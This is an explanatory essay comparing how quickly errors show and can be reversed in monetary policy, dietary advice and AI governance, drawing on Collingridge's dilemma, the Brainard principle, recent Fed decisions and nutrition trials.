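# How feedback speed and reversibility limit lessons from diet and monetary policy for AI

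## What feedback speed and reversibility mean, and why these three cases are compared

Central banks, dietary authorities and the governments now writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI) all have to act while the experts they rely on disagree, and nobody can run the experiment that would settle the matter. Economists dispute how strongly interest rates move prices. Nutrition scientists dispute how much a given fat or sugar adds to the risk of heart disease, and they cannot keep two halves of a population on different diets for forty years to find out. AI researchers dispute how dangerous future systems will be, and they cannot test systems that do not exist yet. Waiting does not avoid the problem, because leaving a rate, a guideline or a law unchanged is also a decision that can be wrong.

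The three fields differ in how soon policymakers discover a mistake and whether they can correct it. A central bank usually finds out fairly soon and changes course, while a dietary authority may not find out for a generation. People disagree about which of these to expect with AI, and some fear an error that nobody could correct. Diet and monetary policy have both developed habits for acting on disputed science, but AI policy can borrow only those that work with the feedback it will get.

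A central bank mainly decides how expensive short-term borrowing is. In the United States, the Federal Open Market Committee sets a target range for the federal funds rate, at which banks lend to one another overnight, and decides how many bonds the Federal Reserve holds. In *On Long and Variable Lags in Monetary Policy*, Bostic (2022) counted six increases between March and November 2022, which raised the range from 0–0.25 per cent to 3.75–4 per cent. The committee meets eight times a year, so it reviewed each of those decisions within weeks.

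A dietary authority decides what to advise people to eat and how firmly, and sometimes what manufacturers must print on labels or add to flour. The US government reissues its dietary guidelines every five years, and school canteens plan meals around them, so the guidelines affect what people eat even if they have never read them.

No single committee sets AI policy. Companies choose whether to train a larger model, how soon to release it, and whether to publish its weights (the numbers that make the model work) for anyone to copy. Governments choose how far to restrict these decisions. The debate is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given date. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) discusses disclosure rules, outside assessment and the reporting of harmful incidents. It also records wide disagreement among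 experts about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Some thought such risks were decades away, while others thought harm to a whole society was possible within months.

### The steps of a feedback loop

*Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulated risky technologies, uses "feedback" to mean the process by which errors in a policy become apparent. Correction also matters for this comparison, so the full process has five steps: somebody makes an error, a sign of it appears, somebody recognises the sign, an authority decides on a correction, and the correction takes effect.

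Their history of pesticides includes a small but complete feedback loop. Farmers began spraying inorganic poisons on fruit trees in the 1870s, and beekeepers soon noticed dying bees. Orchardists doubted this at first, though they needed the bees for pollination. Entomologists then covered a tree and its bees with netting, sprayed as usual, and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling farmers not to spray until the trees had finished blossoming, and the orchardists quickly followed the advice.

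Four intervals lie between the five steps. The feedback lag, the time from a decision to usable evidence of whether it was right, covers only the two intervals leading up to recognition. If a mistaken policy does harm at a steady rate, the damage grows with the total length of all four. Deciding a month sooner therefore prevents as much harm as noticing the mistake a month sooner, though each interval has to be shortened by different means.

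When signs of an error are slow to appear, the delay usually comes from the process being observed, and an authority cannot shorten it. The authority can instead look for a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the later outcome, as blood cholesterol does for heart attacks. It can also deliberately cause the error on a small scale. Biologists did this in the 1970s with recombinant DNA research, which splices genes from one organism into another, when they ran worst-case scenarios under laboratory control. Morone and Woodhouse contrast this with the ozone layer, where no realistic trial was possible.

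Sometimes a warning sign exists but nobody looks for it. More than sixty thousand chemicals were in commercial use in the United States when the two wrote, and only about two thousand had been adequately tested to see whether they cause cancer. The remedy in such cases is monitoring, with some way to rank what to check first. Regulators ranked chemicals by production volume, exposure and structural similarity to known carcinogens.

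People may recognize a harm and still not act on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes this stage for smog, acid rain and ozone depletion. In each case, scientists had honest doubts about a newly discovered mechanism of harm, and those doubts were mixed with advocacy from the industries under threat. Another study may not shorten such a dispute, but a body that already has the legal power to act and a date on which it must meet probably does.

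A correction also takes time to work. The Atlanta Fed (2022) estimates that a change in interest rates takes one and a half to two years to affect prices, though it affects output sooner. A policymaker facing that delay has to act on forecasts or must already have chosen something that responds quickly.

A broken step in the feedback loop is worse than a slow one, because if no sign of a problem ever appears, or nobody has the power to respond to it, making the other steps faster doesn't help.

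### Speed, observability and reversibility

People often use "good feedback" to mean three different properties at once. Speed is how soon feedback arrives after a decision. Observability is whether an error leaves a sign that people can measure and trace to the decision that caused it. Reversibility is whether people can undo the decision, whether they can undo the harm it did, and what each would take.

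Two harms can be equally irreversible but differ in feedback speed, as happened after the 1986 reactor fire at Chernobyl. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the fire killed roughly 35 people through trauma and acute radiation. The cause of those deaths was clear at once. The same article gives a projection of about 4,000 early deaths from cancer among some five million people who received lower doses. Those deaths come slowly, and doctors cannot tell them from cancer deaths that would have occurred anyway.

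Observability can also fail when a risky decision turns out well. Before physicists switched on certain particle colliders, a few experts thought the risk of a planet-destroying event was serious enough to need formal assessment, while others called it impossible. The machines ran and nothing happened, which is the expected result whether the assessment was sound or it was poor and the danger small. More years of data will not show which was the case. This matters wherever the feared event is rare and very large, because a reckless decision with a good outcome leaves no evidence that it was reckless.

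Quick feedback can even mislead. Growers who sprayed arsenic saw better crops within a season, which persuaded them to continue while the poison built up in the soil. Morone and Woodhouse report that by the 1920s some orchard soils held up to 600 parts per million of arsenic, more than forty times the natural amount, and newly planted trees struggled to survive. Rice in parts of the Mississippi Valley was still failing in the 1980s because of past arsenic use.

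The arsenic case also shows why we should distinguish reversing a decision from reversing its harm. A farmer could stop spraying in any year, but the arsenic already in the soil remained. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, provides terms for this distinction. An action has a revoking cost, which changes with time. Whether its effects are reversible also depends on how long they last and whether anything can replace what people lost. He treats reversibility as a matter of degree, running from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with absolute irreversibility at the far end.

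In all three fields, reversing a decision does not always reverse its effects. A central bank can undo a rate rise at its next meeting, but a firm that closed in the meantime stays closed. New dietary guidelines cannot undo a heart attack someone has already had. An AI company can withdraw a model from its own servers in an afternoon, but if it has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies others have made.

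### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known account of how these properties work against each other comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them and be able to change the technology, but that they can seldom do both at once. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about the consequences to justify changing it. By the time the consequences are plain, control is "costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 almost anything about the car's design and use could be changed, but nobody could foresee smog or the problems with leaded petrol. Now everyone can see the effects, but roads, suburbs and jobs depend on the car. Collingridge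 called this growth of dependence entrenchment.

Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct rather than relying on better forecasting, which he thought hopeless. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little harm while it stands, and they can undo the harm quickly and at little expense. Genus and Stirling describe his approach in more detail in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). He used "control cost" to mean what it takes to apply a remedy. Where nobody can estimate it in advance, he favoured options with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if the choice proves wrong. He also advised keeping several technical options open. He identified long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure as predictors of trouble, and found them in nuclear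 power, large irrigation schemes, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle.

Croy objects that the advice assumes the foresight Collingridge says we lack. Ease of correction costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. In 1908 no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes or of the damage they would do, so an engineer told to take the most correctable path could not have identified it. The eventual mistakes might also be trivial, and when a problem is urgent, such as the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible route may be better. The objection is a good one against deciding how much to spend on ease of correction. It is weaker against the list of warning features, because a planner can read lead time and unit size off the plans without predicting anything about society. Croy settles on a milder rule, that some of the options under development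 should always be correctable.

Past outcomes have been better than the dilemma suggests. Morone and Woodhouse expected trial and error to fail for toxic chemicals, but found that long lags had slowed learning without preventing it. One reason, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, is that new technologies often do harm through old mechanisms, such as smoke or waste, which regulators already know how to look for. Even so, rules tend to come after a technology is in use, as with polluting cars, and the article counts such late regulation as a success only if nature is "sufficiently forgiving" and does not suddenly collapse first. It also lists AI among the technologies whose names cover so many different things that controls may easily target the wrong ones.

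For AI, Bommasani and colleagues adopt a version of the problem that the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a survey by 96 experts, calls the "evidence dilemma". Measures based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared, or make mitigation impossible if AI capabilities advance suddenly. In the passage that Croy quotes, Collingridge also called controlling a technology difficult and "not rarely impossible", but he said of the late stage only that control had become costly and slow.

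### Hedging, revision and the three cases

A hedging practice means choosing now in a way that limits the loss if the favoured theory is wrong, while a revision practice means changing a decision once evidence about it arrives. Revision needs every step of the feedback loop to work. Hedging can limit the loss even if no sign of the error ever appears, though someone must have a rough idea of what could go wrong.

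In the 1970s, the US National Institutes of Health prohibited six classes of recombinant DNA experiment and required containment for the rest, then loosened the rules as tests and experience proved reassuring. Of their five cases, Morone and Woodhouse regard this one as the closest to a model: regulators protect first, then learn, then tighten or relax the rules. They say it went so well because the hazard was unusually easy to contain and test.

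Hedges can backfire, as in the "hedging circle" Collingridge described among energy planners. The planners built extra power stations in case demand grew. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply and demand rose, which made the forecast look sound. By insuring against a shortage, the planners had committed themselves more deeply to one way of supplying energy.

How much weight hedging has to carry depends on where a field stands on the three properties.

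| Case | Speed | Observability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary policy | Months for output, up to about two years for prices | Fairly good: regular data, though other causes also move them | Decision: easy. Harm: partly |
| Dietary advice | Often decades | Poor: the diseases have many causes | Decision: easy on paper, slower in people's habits. Harm: little, for those already ill |
| AI policy | Disputed: from days to decades | Disputed: from plain failures to no clear sign | Disputed: from routine repair to none |

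The last row reflects three views of AI. One is that AI's errors will be survivable and will show up as the systems spread, early enough for companies and governments to correct them. Another is that the decisive error will come with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and will leave nobody able to try again. A third is that no single failure need occur, because people may gradually hand over work and decisions to AI while the harm builds without a signal clear enough to act on.

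## Monetary policy: errors that show within months and can be reversed

Central bankers get new economic data on a fixed schedule and plan their decisions around it. In most rich countries, a statistics office publishes consumer prices every month, a few weeks after collecting them. It publishes gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces, every quarter. The committee that sets interest rates typically meets about eight times a year, so in countries with monthly price data, its members have at least one new inflation figure at every meeting.

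Australia and New Zealand have been slow to adopt monthly consumer price indexes. Until November 2025, Australia's main index was quarterly, with only a partial monthly indicator in between. The Australian Bureau of Statistics scheduled the first complete monthly index, covering October, for 26 November. New Zealand's index is still quarterly, and the first official monthly release will come in July 2027, according to the New Zealand Government's *CPI reported monthly from 2027* (2026). The Reserve Bank of New Zealand (RBNZ), the country's central bank, will go from seven scheduled rate decisions a year to eight in 2027. It gives the monthly index as the reason in *OCR decision dates and Financial Stability Report dates to February 2028* (2026). The change will match the schedules in Australia and Britain, as Husna notes in *RBNZ to Add More Policy Meetings in 2027* (2026). The RBNZ can also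 change rates between scheduled dates, and has done so before.

More frequent figures take time to become useful. Many prices rise and fall with the seasons, and the standard methods for removing this pattern need at least three years of monthly data. For 46 per cent of the Australian consumer price basket, by weight, the monthly series began only in 2024. Until about April 2027, a jump in the monthly index may therefore be a seasonal effect that has not yet been measured. *The Transition to a Complete Monthly CPI* (2025), from the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA), explains that the RBA will for now rely mainly on quarterly figures to judge underlying inflation. It will also keep forecasting by quarter, because GDP and labour costs are still published quarterly.

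### How long a rate change takes to work

A central bank can quickly see from monthly figures that prices are rising too fast, but it takes much longer to find out whether its last decision was right. A higher interest rate makes borrowing more expensive, so households and firms spend less, and firms that sell less raise their prices more slowly. Each stage takes time, and meanwhile oil prices, taxes and harvests also affect prices.

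Economists estimate how long a change in interest rates takes to affect prices by isolating changes that the state of the economy does not explain, then tracing what happened to prices afterwards. Havránek and Rusnák (2012), in *Transmission Lags of Monetary Policy*, collected 198 such estimates from 67 studies of 30 countries, defining the lag as the time until the effect on prices peaks. After they corrected for weaknesses in some of the studies, the average was 29 months, with a standard deviation of 19. Their uncorrected averages were 42 months for the United States and 48 for the euro area, but only 11 to 19 months for five newer members of the European Union. The best explanation they found for these differences was financial development. Banks and other institutions in large rich economies have more ways to protect themselves against unexpected rate changes, which delays the effect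 on prices.

The average combines two kinds of estimate. In 98 of the 198 estimates, prices were still falling when the researchers stopped tracking them, usually after five years, and Havránek and Rusnák recorded the last month as the lag. Those lags average 49 months. In the other 100, prices clearly reached a low point, after 18 months on average. A central bank may see some effect well before the maximum effect on prices. The Atlanta Fed's estimate of one and a half to two years is for a noticeable response, so it is consistent with a later maximum.

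Newer work suggests that the effect is weaker and even slower. *Interest rate hikes are less powerful in reducing inflation than conventional wisdom*, by Enzinger, Gechert and colleagues, combines 409 studies. On a simple average, a rise of one percentage point in interest rates lowers output by about 1 per cent after two years and prices by about 0.75 per cent after four to five years. But researchers prefer to publish results that are statistically significant and fit the theory. After correction for this bias, the largest effects shrink to around 0.25 per cent for output and 0.15 per cent for prices. Nobody could pick out a 0.15 per cent change, spread over several years, in the monthly price index. If the corrected figures are right, the difficulty of seeing the effect is as much of an obstacle as the delay.

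Central banks therefore judge past decisions with models. Bobasu, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2025) did this for the euro area's rate rises of 2022–23 in *Empirical benchmarks for ESCB models*. Using several models, they compared the effects of the actual path of interest rates with those of the path that financial markets had expected at the end of 2021, which was about four percentage points lower. They concluded that the rises had curbed inflation and slowed growth, though by notably different amounts in different models. Prices responded more strongly in the central banks' models than in published studies, especially in the first two years, so a central bank that trusts such a model will expect results too soon.

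Slow feedback on single decisions does less damage than these figures suggest, because a central bank can correct an error without knowing its cause. If inflation is 4 per cent and the target is 2, the committee can raise rates without settling whether last year's rate rise was too small or a drought raised food prices. Central banks also use forecasts in place of outcomes, much as doctors use surrogate endpoints. Most central banks with an inflation target aim at inflation 12 to 24 months ahead, according to Havránek and Rusnák.

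### When later data change the verdict

Some of the figures on a committee's table are themselves wrong, and statisticians correct them only after the decision. Orphanides (1997), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, a paper that the American Economic Review published in 2001, measured how much this matters. He used the Taylor rule, a simple formula for the interest rate that economists often use as a benchmark:

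interest rate = 1 + 1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which output is above or below what the economy can sustain. With inflation at 3 per cent and output 2 per cent below that level, the rule recommends an interest rate of 4.5 per cent. If statisticians later find that output was at the sustainable level, the rule would have recommended 5.5 per cent for that quarter.

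Orphanides used the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff had prepared for meetings between 1987 and 1992 to work out what the rule would have recommended at the time. He then repeated the calculation with data as they stood in late 1994. The largest difference between the two sets of recommendations was almost two percentage points. The standard deviation of the difference was 0.58 points, slightly more than that of the quarterly change in the interest rate itself. Much of the revision came early, and the recommendation for a given quarter could shift by up to 1.7 points within a year.

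Data revisions can reverse a judgement about whether policy was too loose or too tight. The federal funds rate in 1992 was lower than the rule recommended on the revised data, and some observers praised the Fed for helping the economy through a period of financial strain. The rate was higher than the rule recommended on the data available in 1992. The recovery looked much weaker at the time than it did later. The committee of economists that dates US recessions did not announce until December 1992 that the latest one had ended in March 1991.

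An error can also last for years, even when its effects are visible, if policymakers misread its cause. In *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy* (2018), Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, describes the high inflation that began around 1965 and reached double digits by the early 1980s. Policymakers had price data throughout, but they underestimated the natural rate of unemployment, the level below which a shortage of workers starts to push up inflation. They believed the economy had room to grow when, for most of the period, it was already overheating. Powell says they put too much weight on that estimate and too little on the growing evidence that people expected more inflation.

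In the late 1990s the estimate was wrong in the other direction. Unemployment had fallen below the supposed natural rate, and many members of the committee wanted to raise rates before inflation appeared. Alan Greenspan, the chair, suspected that rising productivity had changed the economy, and persuaded them to wait from one meeting to the next. The Fed raised rates only once between mid-1996 and late 1998, and inflation fell. Greenspan relied less on a better estimate than on the committee's frequent meetings. If he was wrong, clearer signs of inflation would appear and the committee could raise rates a few weeks later than it might have.

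The American inflation of 2021–23 shows how long each part of the feedback loop can take. In March 2021 consumer prices were 2.6 per cent higher than a year earlier, and the related index that the Fed uses for its target also rose past 2 per cent that month. The Fed first raised rates a year later, in March 2022. Inflation peaked at 9.1 per cent in June 2022, and the Fed made the last of its eleven rate increases in July 2023. Late data explain little of that first year's delay, because each monthly figure came out within about two weeks of the month's end. Policymakers saw the rise but expected it to pass as pandemic shortages eased, and they had announced in 2020 that they would tolerate inflation moderately above target after a long spell below it. The peak came only three months after the first rate increase, too soon for higher rates to have caused most of the turnaround if the estimated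 lags are roughly right.

### The Brainard principle

Nobody knows exactly how strongly interest rates affect the economy, so a central bank has to decide how far to trust its best guess. The American economist William Brainard gave the standard answer in *Uncertainty and the Effectiveness of Policy* (1967), which is that a policymaker who is unsure of a move's effect should make a smaller one. Powell compares this to starting with a smaller dose of a medicine whose strength is unknown.

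Suppose inflation is g points above target and the central bank makes a move of size x, which closes bx points of the gap. The bank does not know b, but its best guess is a, with variance s². Suppose also that the cost of a miss is the square of the remaining gap. A miss of two points is then four times as bad as a miss of one, and overshooting is as bad as falling short. The expected cost of the move is

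(g − ax)² + s²x²

The first term is the cost if the best guess is right. The second is the cost of being unsure, which grows with the size of the move. To find the cheapest move, set the derivative with respect to x to zero:

−2a(g − ax) + 2s²x = 0

Solving for x gives

x = (g/a) × 1/(1 + s²/a²)

Here g/a is the move the bank would make if it were certain, and the fraction is the discount for uncertainty. The discount reflects only uncertainty about the move's effect. A shock unrelated to b, which might push inflation up or down whatever the bank does, adds the same amount to the expected loss from every move, so the best move stays the same.

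If the gap is 2 points, with a = 1 and s = 0.5, the discount is 1/1.25, or 0.8, so the best move is 1.6 instead of 2. To see what the bank gains, suppose b is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, which gives the same mean and variance.

| True strength of the policy (b) | Gap left after a move of 1.6 | Gap left after a move of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Average squared gap | 0.8 | 1.0 |

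The smaller move does slightly worse if policy is weak and much better if it is strong. On average it leaves 0.4 points of the gap open. The bank then checks inflation again and makes a second move, which it expects to cut the gap from 0.4 points to 0.08. By being cautious, the bank has delayed a fifth of the correction by one round, but it has seen the result of its first move before choosing the second. If inflation has fallen by only 0.8 points, the bank knows that policy is weak, so it can move further.

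This means central banks lose little by being cautious, but only if the first move has had time to work before they make the second. The next meeting is about six weeks away, and the full effect on prices may take years. A committee that looked only at current inflation would still see a gap of about 2 points at the next meeting and would again make a move expected to close 1.6 points. Together, the two moves would be expected to close 3.2 points, overshooting by 1.2. To take small steps safely, the committee has to account for effects that have not yet appeared, and it needs its models to estimate them.

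The example is somewhat optimistic. Bobasu and colleagues report that the 95 per cent uncertainty range around a typical estimate includes zero, though the 68 per cent range eventually excludes it. Taken at face value, this puts s between half of a and all of it, so the discount would be between 0.8 and 0.5. At 0.5, a central bank would make only half the move that its best guess suggests.

### When central banks abandon caution

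Powell named two cases in which doing too little does more harm than doing too much. The first is when a central bank is trying to prevent a severe event, such as a financial crisis or a long period with interest rates stuck at their floor. He said that a promise to do whatever it takes works better in such a case than "We will take cautious steps toward doing whatever it takes." Rates cannot go far below zero, because people would hold cash instead of paying a bank to keep their money. A central bank that cuts too timidly may reach that floor in a deep slump and be unable to cut further.

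The other case is when people's expectations of inflation start to drift. If workers and firms come to expect 5 per cent inflation, workers ask for higher wages and firms set higher prices, and inflation rises towards the level they expected. A weak first response may convince them that the central bank won't act, so the gap grows before the second round.

Brainard assumes that overshooting and falling short are equally bad, which is not true in either case. Suppose falling short is w times as bad as overshooting by the same amount. In the example above, the best move becomes (6 + 2w)/(4.5 + 0.5w). With w = 1 this is 1.6, as before. With w = 3 it is exactly 2, the move the bank would make if it were certain, and with w = 5 it is about 2.3. So when falling short is more than three times as bad, the same uncertainty that justified a smaller move justifies a larger one.

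In June 2022 the Fed feared that inflation expectations were drifting, and it raised rates by 0.75 points instead of the half point it had signalled. Powell partly justified the increase, the largest in decades, by citing a survey in which households' long-term inflation expectations had jumped to 3.3 per cent. Two weeks later the final version of the survey put the figure at 3.1. The revision made little difference to policy, since the Fed went on to make three more increases of the same size.

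Powell offered no formula for recognising these cases. He cited Fed staff simulations in which no single simple approach worked well across a broad range of plausible conditions. A committee can therefore also misjudge when caution becomes dangerous.

### Why banking crises need a different method

Adjusting policy in response to results works poorly for bank stability. Crises are rare, so a decade without one may mean that banks are sound or just lucky. A crisis can also destroy firms and jobs that no later rate cut restores. Inflation may not signal the danger in advance either. Powell noted in his 2018 speech that before the US recessions of 2001 and 2007–09, the dangerous excesses had appeared mainly in financial markets rather than in inflation.

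Regulators therefore require banks to prepare for losses before any sign of them appears. The main tool is capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Under the international rules known as Basel III, a bank must fund at least 4.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets with the strongest form of capital, plus a buffer of 2.5 per cent. A bank that loses part of the buffer can keep operating, but it faces limits on the dividends and bonuses it pays. Regulators can add up to another 2.5 percentage points when lending is growing dangerously fast. The buffer is a hedging practice, because it absorbs losses from causes that nobody predicted. It has a running cost, since banks often find it more expensive to fund loans with capital than with debt, and regulators cannot tell from a year without a crisis whether the buffer was too large.

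Stress tests supply some of the missing feedback by letting supervisors find a bank's weaknesses without waiting for a real recession. The Fed ran its first large one in 2009, during the financial crisis. It now invents a severe recession, estimates how much each large bank would lose over nine quarters, and uses the results in setting the bank's capital buffer.

Stress tests can detect only the weaknesses that their scenarios expose. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates had cut the value of its long-term bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw. The severe scenario in the Fed's 2022 test assumed short-term rates would stay near zero, and the bank had not been large enough for long enough to take part. Its capital had also looked ample because accounting rules let it exclude most of its bond losses from the calculation. A capital buffer protects against unexpected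 losses only up to its size, and only if the capital is measured properly.

### What the Fed did when the data stopped

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve, which has perhaps the richest supply of data of any central bank, lost much of it. The US government shut down on 1 October because Congress had not agreed on funding, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped collecting most prices. The Fed's committee still cut rates on 29 October by a quarter of a point, to a range of 3.75–4 per cent. Two members dissented, one because he wanted a cut of half a point and the other because he wanted no cut.

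According to MNI's *Rough Transcript of Powell’s Press Conference on Oct. 29, 2025* (2025), Powell defended the decision by citing the evidence the committee still had: state-level claims for unemployment benefit, private measures of prices and wages, and the Beige Book, the Fed's collection of reports from businesses around the country. He thought these would reveal any large change in the economy, though not the detail. He also explained that revised data had already influenced the committee that year. Over the summer, statisticians had cut their estimates of job creation, which made the labour market look much weaker than it had at the July meeting.

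When a reporter asked about the next meeting, Powell compared the situation to driving in fog, where a driver slows down. He called slowing down a possibility but would not commit to it. The lack of data outlasted the shutdown. On 21 November the bureau cancelled the October price report. Bloomberg Law's *BLS Axes October CPI Report, Sets Dec. 18 for November Data* (2025) reported that the bureau could still obtain some of the missing prices, but not enough for an index. It had cancelled the October employment report for similar reasons. The November price index was due on 18 December, eight days after the committee's decision.

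The committee did not slow down and cut by another quarter point on 10 December, to 3.5–3.75 per cent, because most members thought the risk to jobs had grown. Unemployment had risen by September, the last month with an official figure. Powell added that the official job numbers were probably too high and that employment might already be shrinking. Of the three members who dissented this time, one again wanted a larger cut and two wanted no change. One of those two, Chicago Fed president Austan Goolsbee, argued that the committee should have waited for the missing data, especially on inflation, because a few weeks' delay carried little extra risk.

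Brainard's argument does not settle this dispute. In the simple model, a central bank should take a smaller step only if it is unsure how strongly its move will work. A missing price index makes it less sure how large the gap is, but doesn't add to its doubt about the effect of the move. Goolsbee argued from the option value of waiting, since the data were due soon and a cut would still be available in January. The majority could reply that the labour market would keep weakening in the meantime, and that they could reverse a mistaken cut at the next meeting. After the December cut, Powell said that rates were now at a level that allowed the committee to wait and see.

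The November report put inflation at 2.7 per cent, lower than most forecasters had expected, but many economists distrusted it. The bureau was missing October data and had in effect assumed that rents did not rise that month. That assumption would hold down measured inflation until the following spring, because the bureau surveys each group of rented homes only every six months.

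## Diet: errors that can take decades to show

A dietary authority often has no date by which it can expect evidence about its advice, whereas a central bank that loses a month of price data knows when the next figures are due. In 1980 the first US dietary guidelines told people to avoid too much fat, saturated fat and cholesterol. Someone who was twenty then is only now reaching the age at which heart attacks become common. The government has had to revise its advice every five years without knowing how that generation would fare.

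### Why the evidence comes slowly

Heart disease, type 2 diabetes and most cancers develop for years before anyone notices a symptom. In 1953 US Army pathologists reported visible disease in the coronary arteries of 77 per cent of the 300 soldiers killed in Korea whose hearts they had examined. The soldiers' average age was 22, and most such men would have felt well for decades. Epidemiologists call the gap between the first damage and the diagnosis "latency". It sets a minimum delay for feedback on advice to healthy young people, however good the research is.

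Even a long wait doesn't show what caused a result, because people who change one part of their diet usually change others. Those who eat less fat tend to eat more vegetables, and they may also smoke less and exercise more. In many studies, people who ate plenty of food rich in beta-carotene, the orange pigment in carrots, had less lung cancer. Researchers then gave beta-carotene pills to half of 29,133 male smokers in Finland. In 1994 they reported that the men who took the pills had 18 per cent more lung cancer than those who didn't.

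Researchers also have to rely on what people say they eat. *Low-Fat Dietary Pattern and Risk of Invasive Breast Cancer* (Prentice, Caan and colleagues, 2006) summarises how this muddled the evidence on fat and breast cancer. When researchers asked women who already had cancer about their past diets and compared them with healthy women, those who reported eating the most fat had up to 46 per cent more risk than those who reported the least. When researchers asked healthy women about their diets and then waited to see who fell ill, the difference was about 5 per cent, perhaps because a diagnosis changes how a woman remembers her diet. One study also found a link when it used women's food diaries but none when it used a questionnaire.

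A randomised trial avoids much of this, because chance decides who gets which diet, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. But participants have to shop, cook and eat differently for years, and researchers need tens of thousands of participants to detect a modest change in the rate of a disease that few will get in any one year. As late as 2019, Ligibel could name only one trial large enough to test whether a lifestyle change prevents cancer (*Is It Time to Give Breast Cancer Patients a Prescription*).

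### The low-fat trial of the Women's Health Initiative

That trial was part of the Women's Health Initiative, a US research programme on the health of older women. Between 1993 and 1998 its researchers enrolled 48,835 women aged 50 to 79 at 40 clinics. They randomly assigned 19,541 to a low-fat diet and left the other 29,294 to eat as usual. The women on the diet aimed to get 20 per cent of their energy from fat and to eat at least five servings of fruit and vegetables and six of grains a day. They attended 18 group sessions with a nutritionist in the first year and four a year after that.

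The researchers published the main results in February 2006, after following the women for 8.1 years on average.

| Outcome | Cases on the diet (share of women per year) | Cases in the comparison group | Difference in risk (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive breast cancer | 655 (0.42%) | 1,072 (0.45%) | 9% lower (17% lower to 1% higher) |
| Coronary heart disease | 1,000 (0.63%) | 1,549 (0.65%) | 3% lower (10% lower to 6% higher) |
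| Stroke | 434 (0.28%) | 642 (0.27%) | 2% higher (10% lower to 15% higher) |

The figures for heart disease and stroke come from a companion paper, *Low-fat dietary pattern and risk of cardiovascular disease* (2006). None of the three differences was large enough to rule out chance.

The breast cancer result is especially hard to interpret. The researchers planning the trial assumed that a woman who got 20 per cent of her energy from fat would have half the risk of one who got 40 per cent, and that the benefit would take ten years to build up. They expected fat intake in the two groups to differ by 13 percentage points at first and 11 later. On those assumptions, the diet would prevent 14 per cent of cases, and the trial would have an 86 per cent chance of detecting that reduction.

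The actual gap was 10.7 points after one year and 8.1 after six. Only 31 per cent of the women on the diet reached the fat target in the first year, and 14 per cent in the sixth. When Prentice and colleagues redid the calculation with these figures and the shorter follow-up, the expected reduction fell to 8 or 9 per cent and the chance of detecting it to about 60 per cent. The observed 9 per cent matches this revised prediction but is also compatible with no effect, so believers and sceptics could both keep their views thirteen years after the first woman enrolled. Prentice complained at a conference that the results had been reported far too dismissively, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Low-fat diet probably does help prevent breast cancer*.

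Even the size of the dietary change is uncertain. The questionnaire put the women's average fat intake before the trial at 37.8 per cent of energy, but food diaries from a sample of them put the median at 32.3. Part of the discrepancy arose because the trial admitted only women who scored at least 32 per cent on the questionnaire, which favoured those who happened to overstate their fat intake. After a year, women in the comparison group reported eating almost 200 fewer calories a day, though nobody had asked them to cut down. They had lost an average of 0.4 kilograms, whereas a real cut of that size would normally lead to a loss of several kilograms. Blood tests did confirm some of the differences between the groups. But because the diet changed fat, vegetables and grains together, even a clear result would not have shown which of them mattered.

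The researchers kept following the women after the diet sessions ended. *Low-fat dietary pattern and dietary advanced glycation end-products intake* reports that, over 20 years, those assigned to the diet were 21 per cent less likely to die of breast cancer, with a range from 3 to 36 per cent. This evidence for the diet is weaker than it looks because the trial's designers had chosen new cases, rather than deaths, as the main outcome. If the effect is real, it took about 25 years from the start of the trial to see it.

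### The end of sugar rationing in Britain

Nobody could run a trial that controlled what babies ate and then followed them into old age. The British government accidentally came close in September 1953, when it ended the sugar rationing that had been in place since the Second World War. Adults ate about 41 grams of sugar a day at the start of that year and about 80 by the third quarter of 1954.

A child conceived in 1952 spent part of its first thousand days, from conception to about age two, under sugar rationing, while a child conceived in 1954 did not. Parents could influence their child's group only through the date of conception. *Exposure to sugar rationing in the first 1000 days of life* (Gracner, Boone and Gertler, 2024) compared the two groups using UK Biobank, a research database that recruited half a million volunteers between 2006 and 2010. The people studied were born between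 late 1951 and early 1956, so they were in their fifties when they joined the database. There were more than 60,000 of them, according to UK Biobank.

The people exposed to rationing had about 35 per cent lower risk of type 2 diabetes and 20 per cent lower risk of high blood pressure. Among those who did develop the diseases, diabetes began four years later and high blood pressure two years later. Rationing during pregnancy alone accounted for about a third of the reduction in risk, and the benefit grew if rationing continued past six months of age, when babies start on solid food. In *Exposure to sugar rationing in first 1000 days after conception*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) followed much the same group until 2023 and found 20 per cent less cardiovascular disease among people who had lived under rationing in the womb and for at least a year afterwards.

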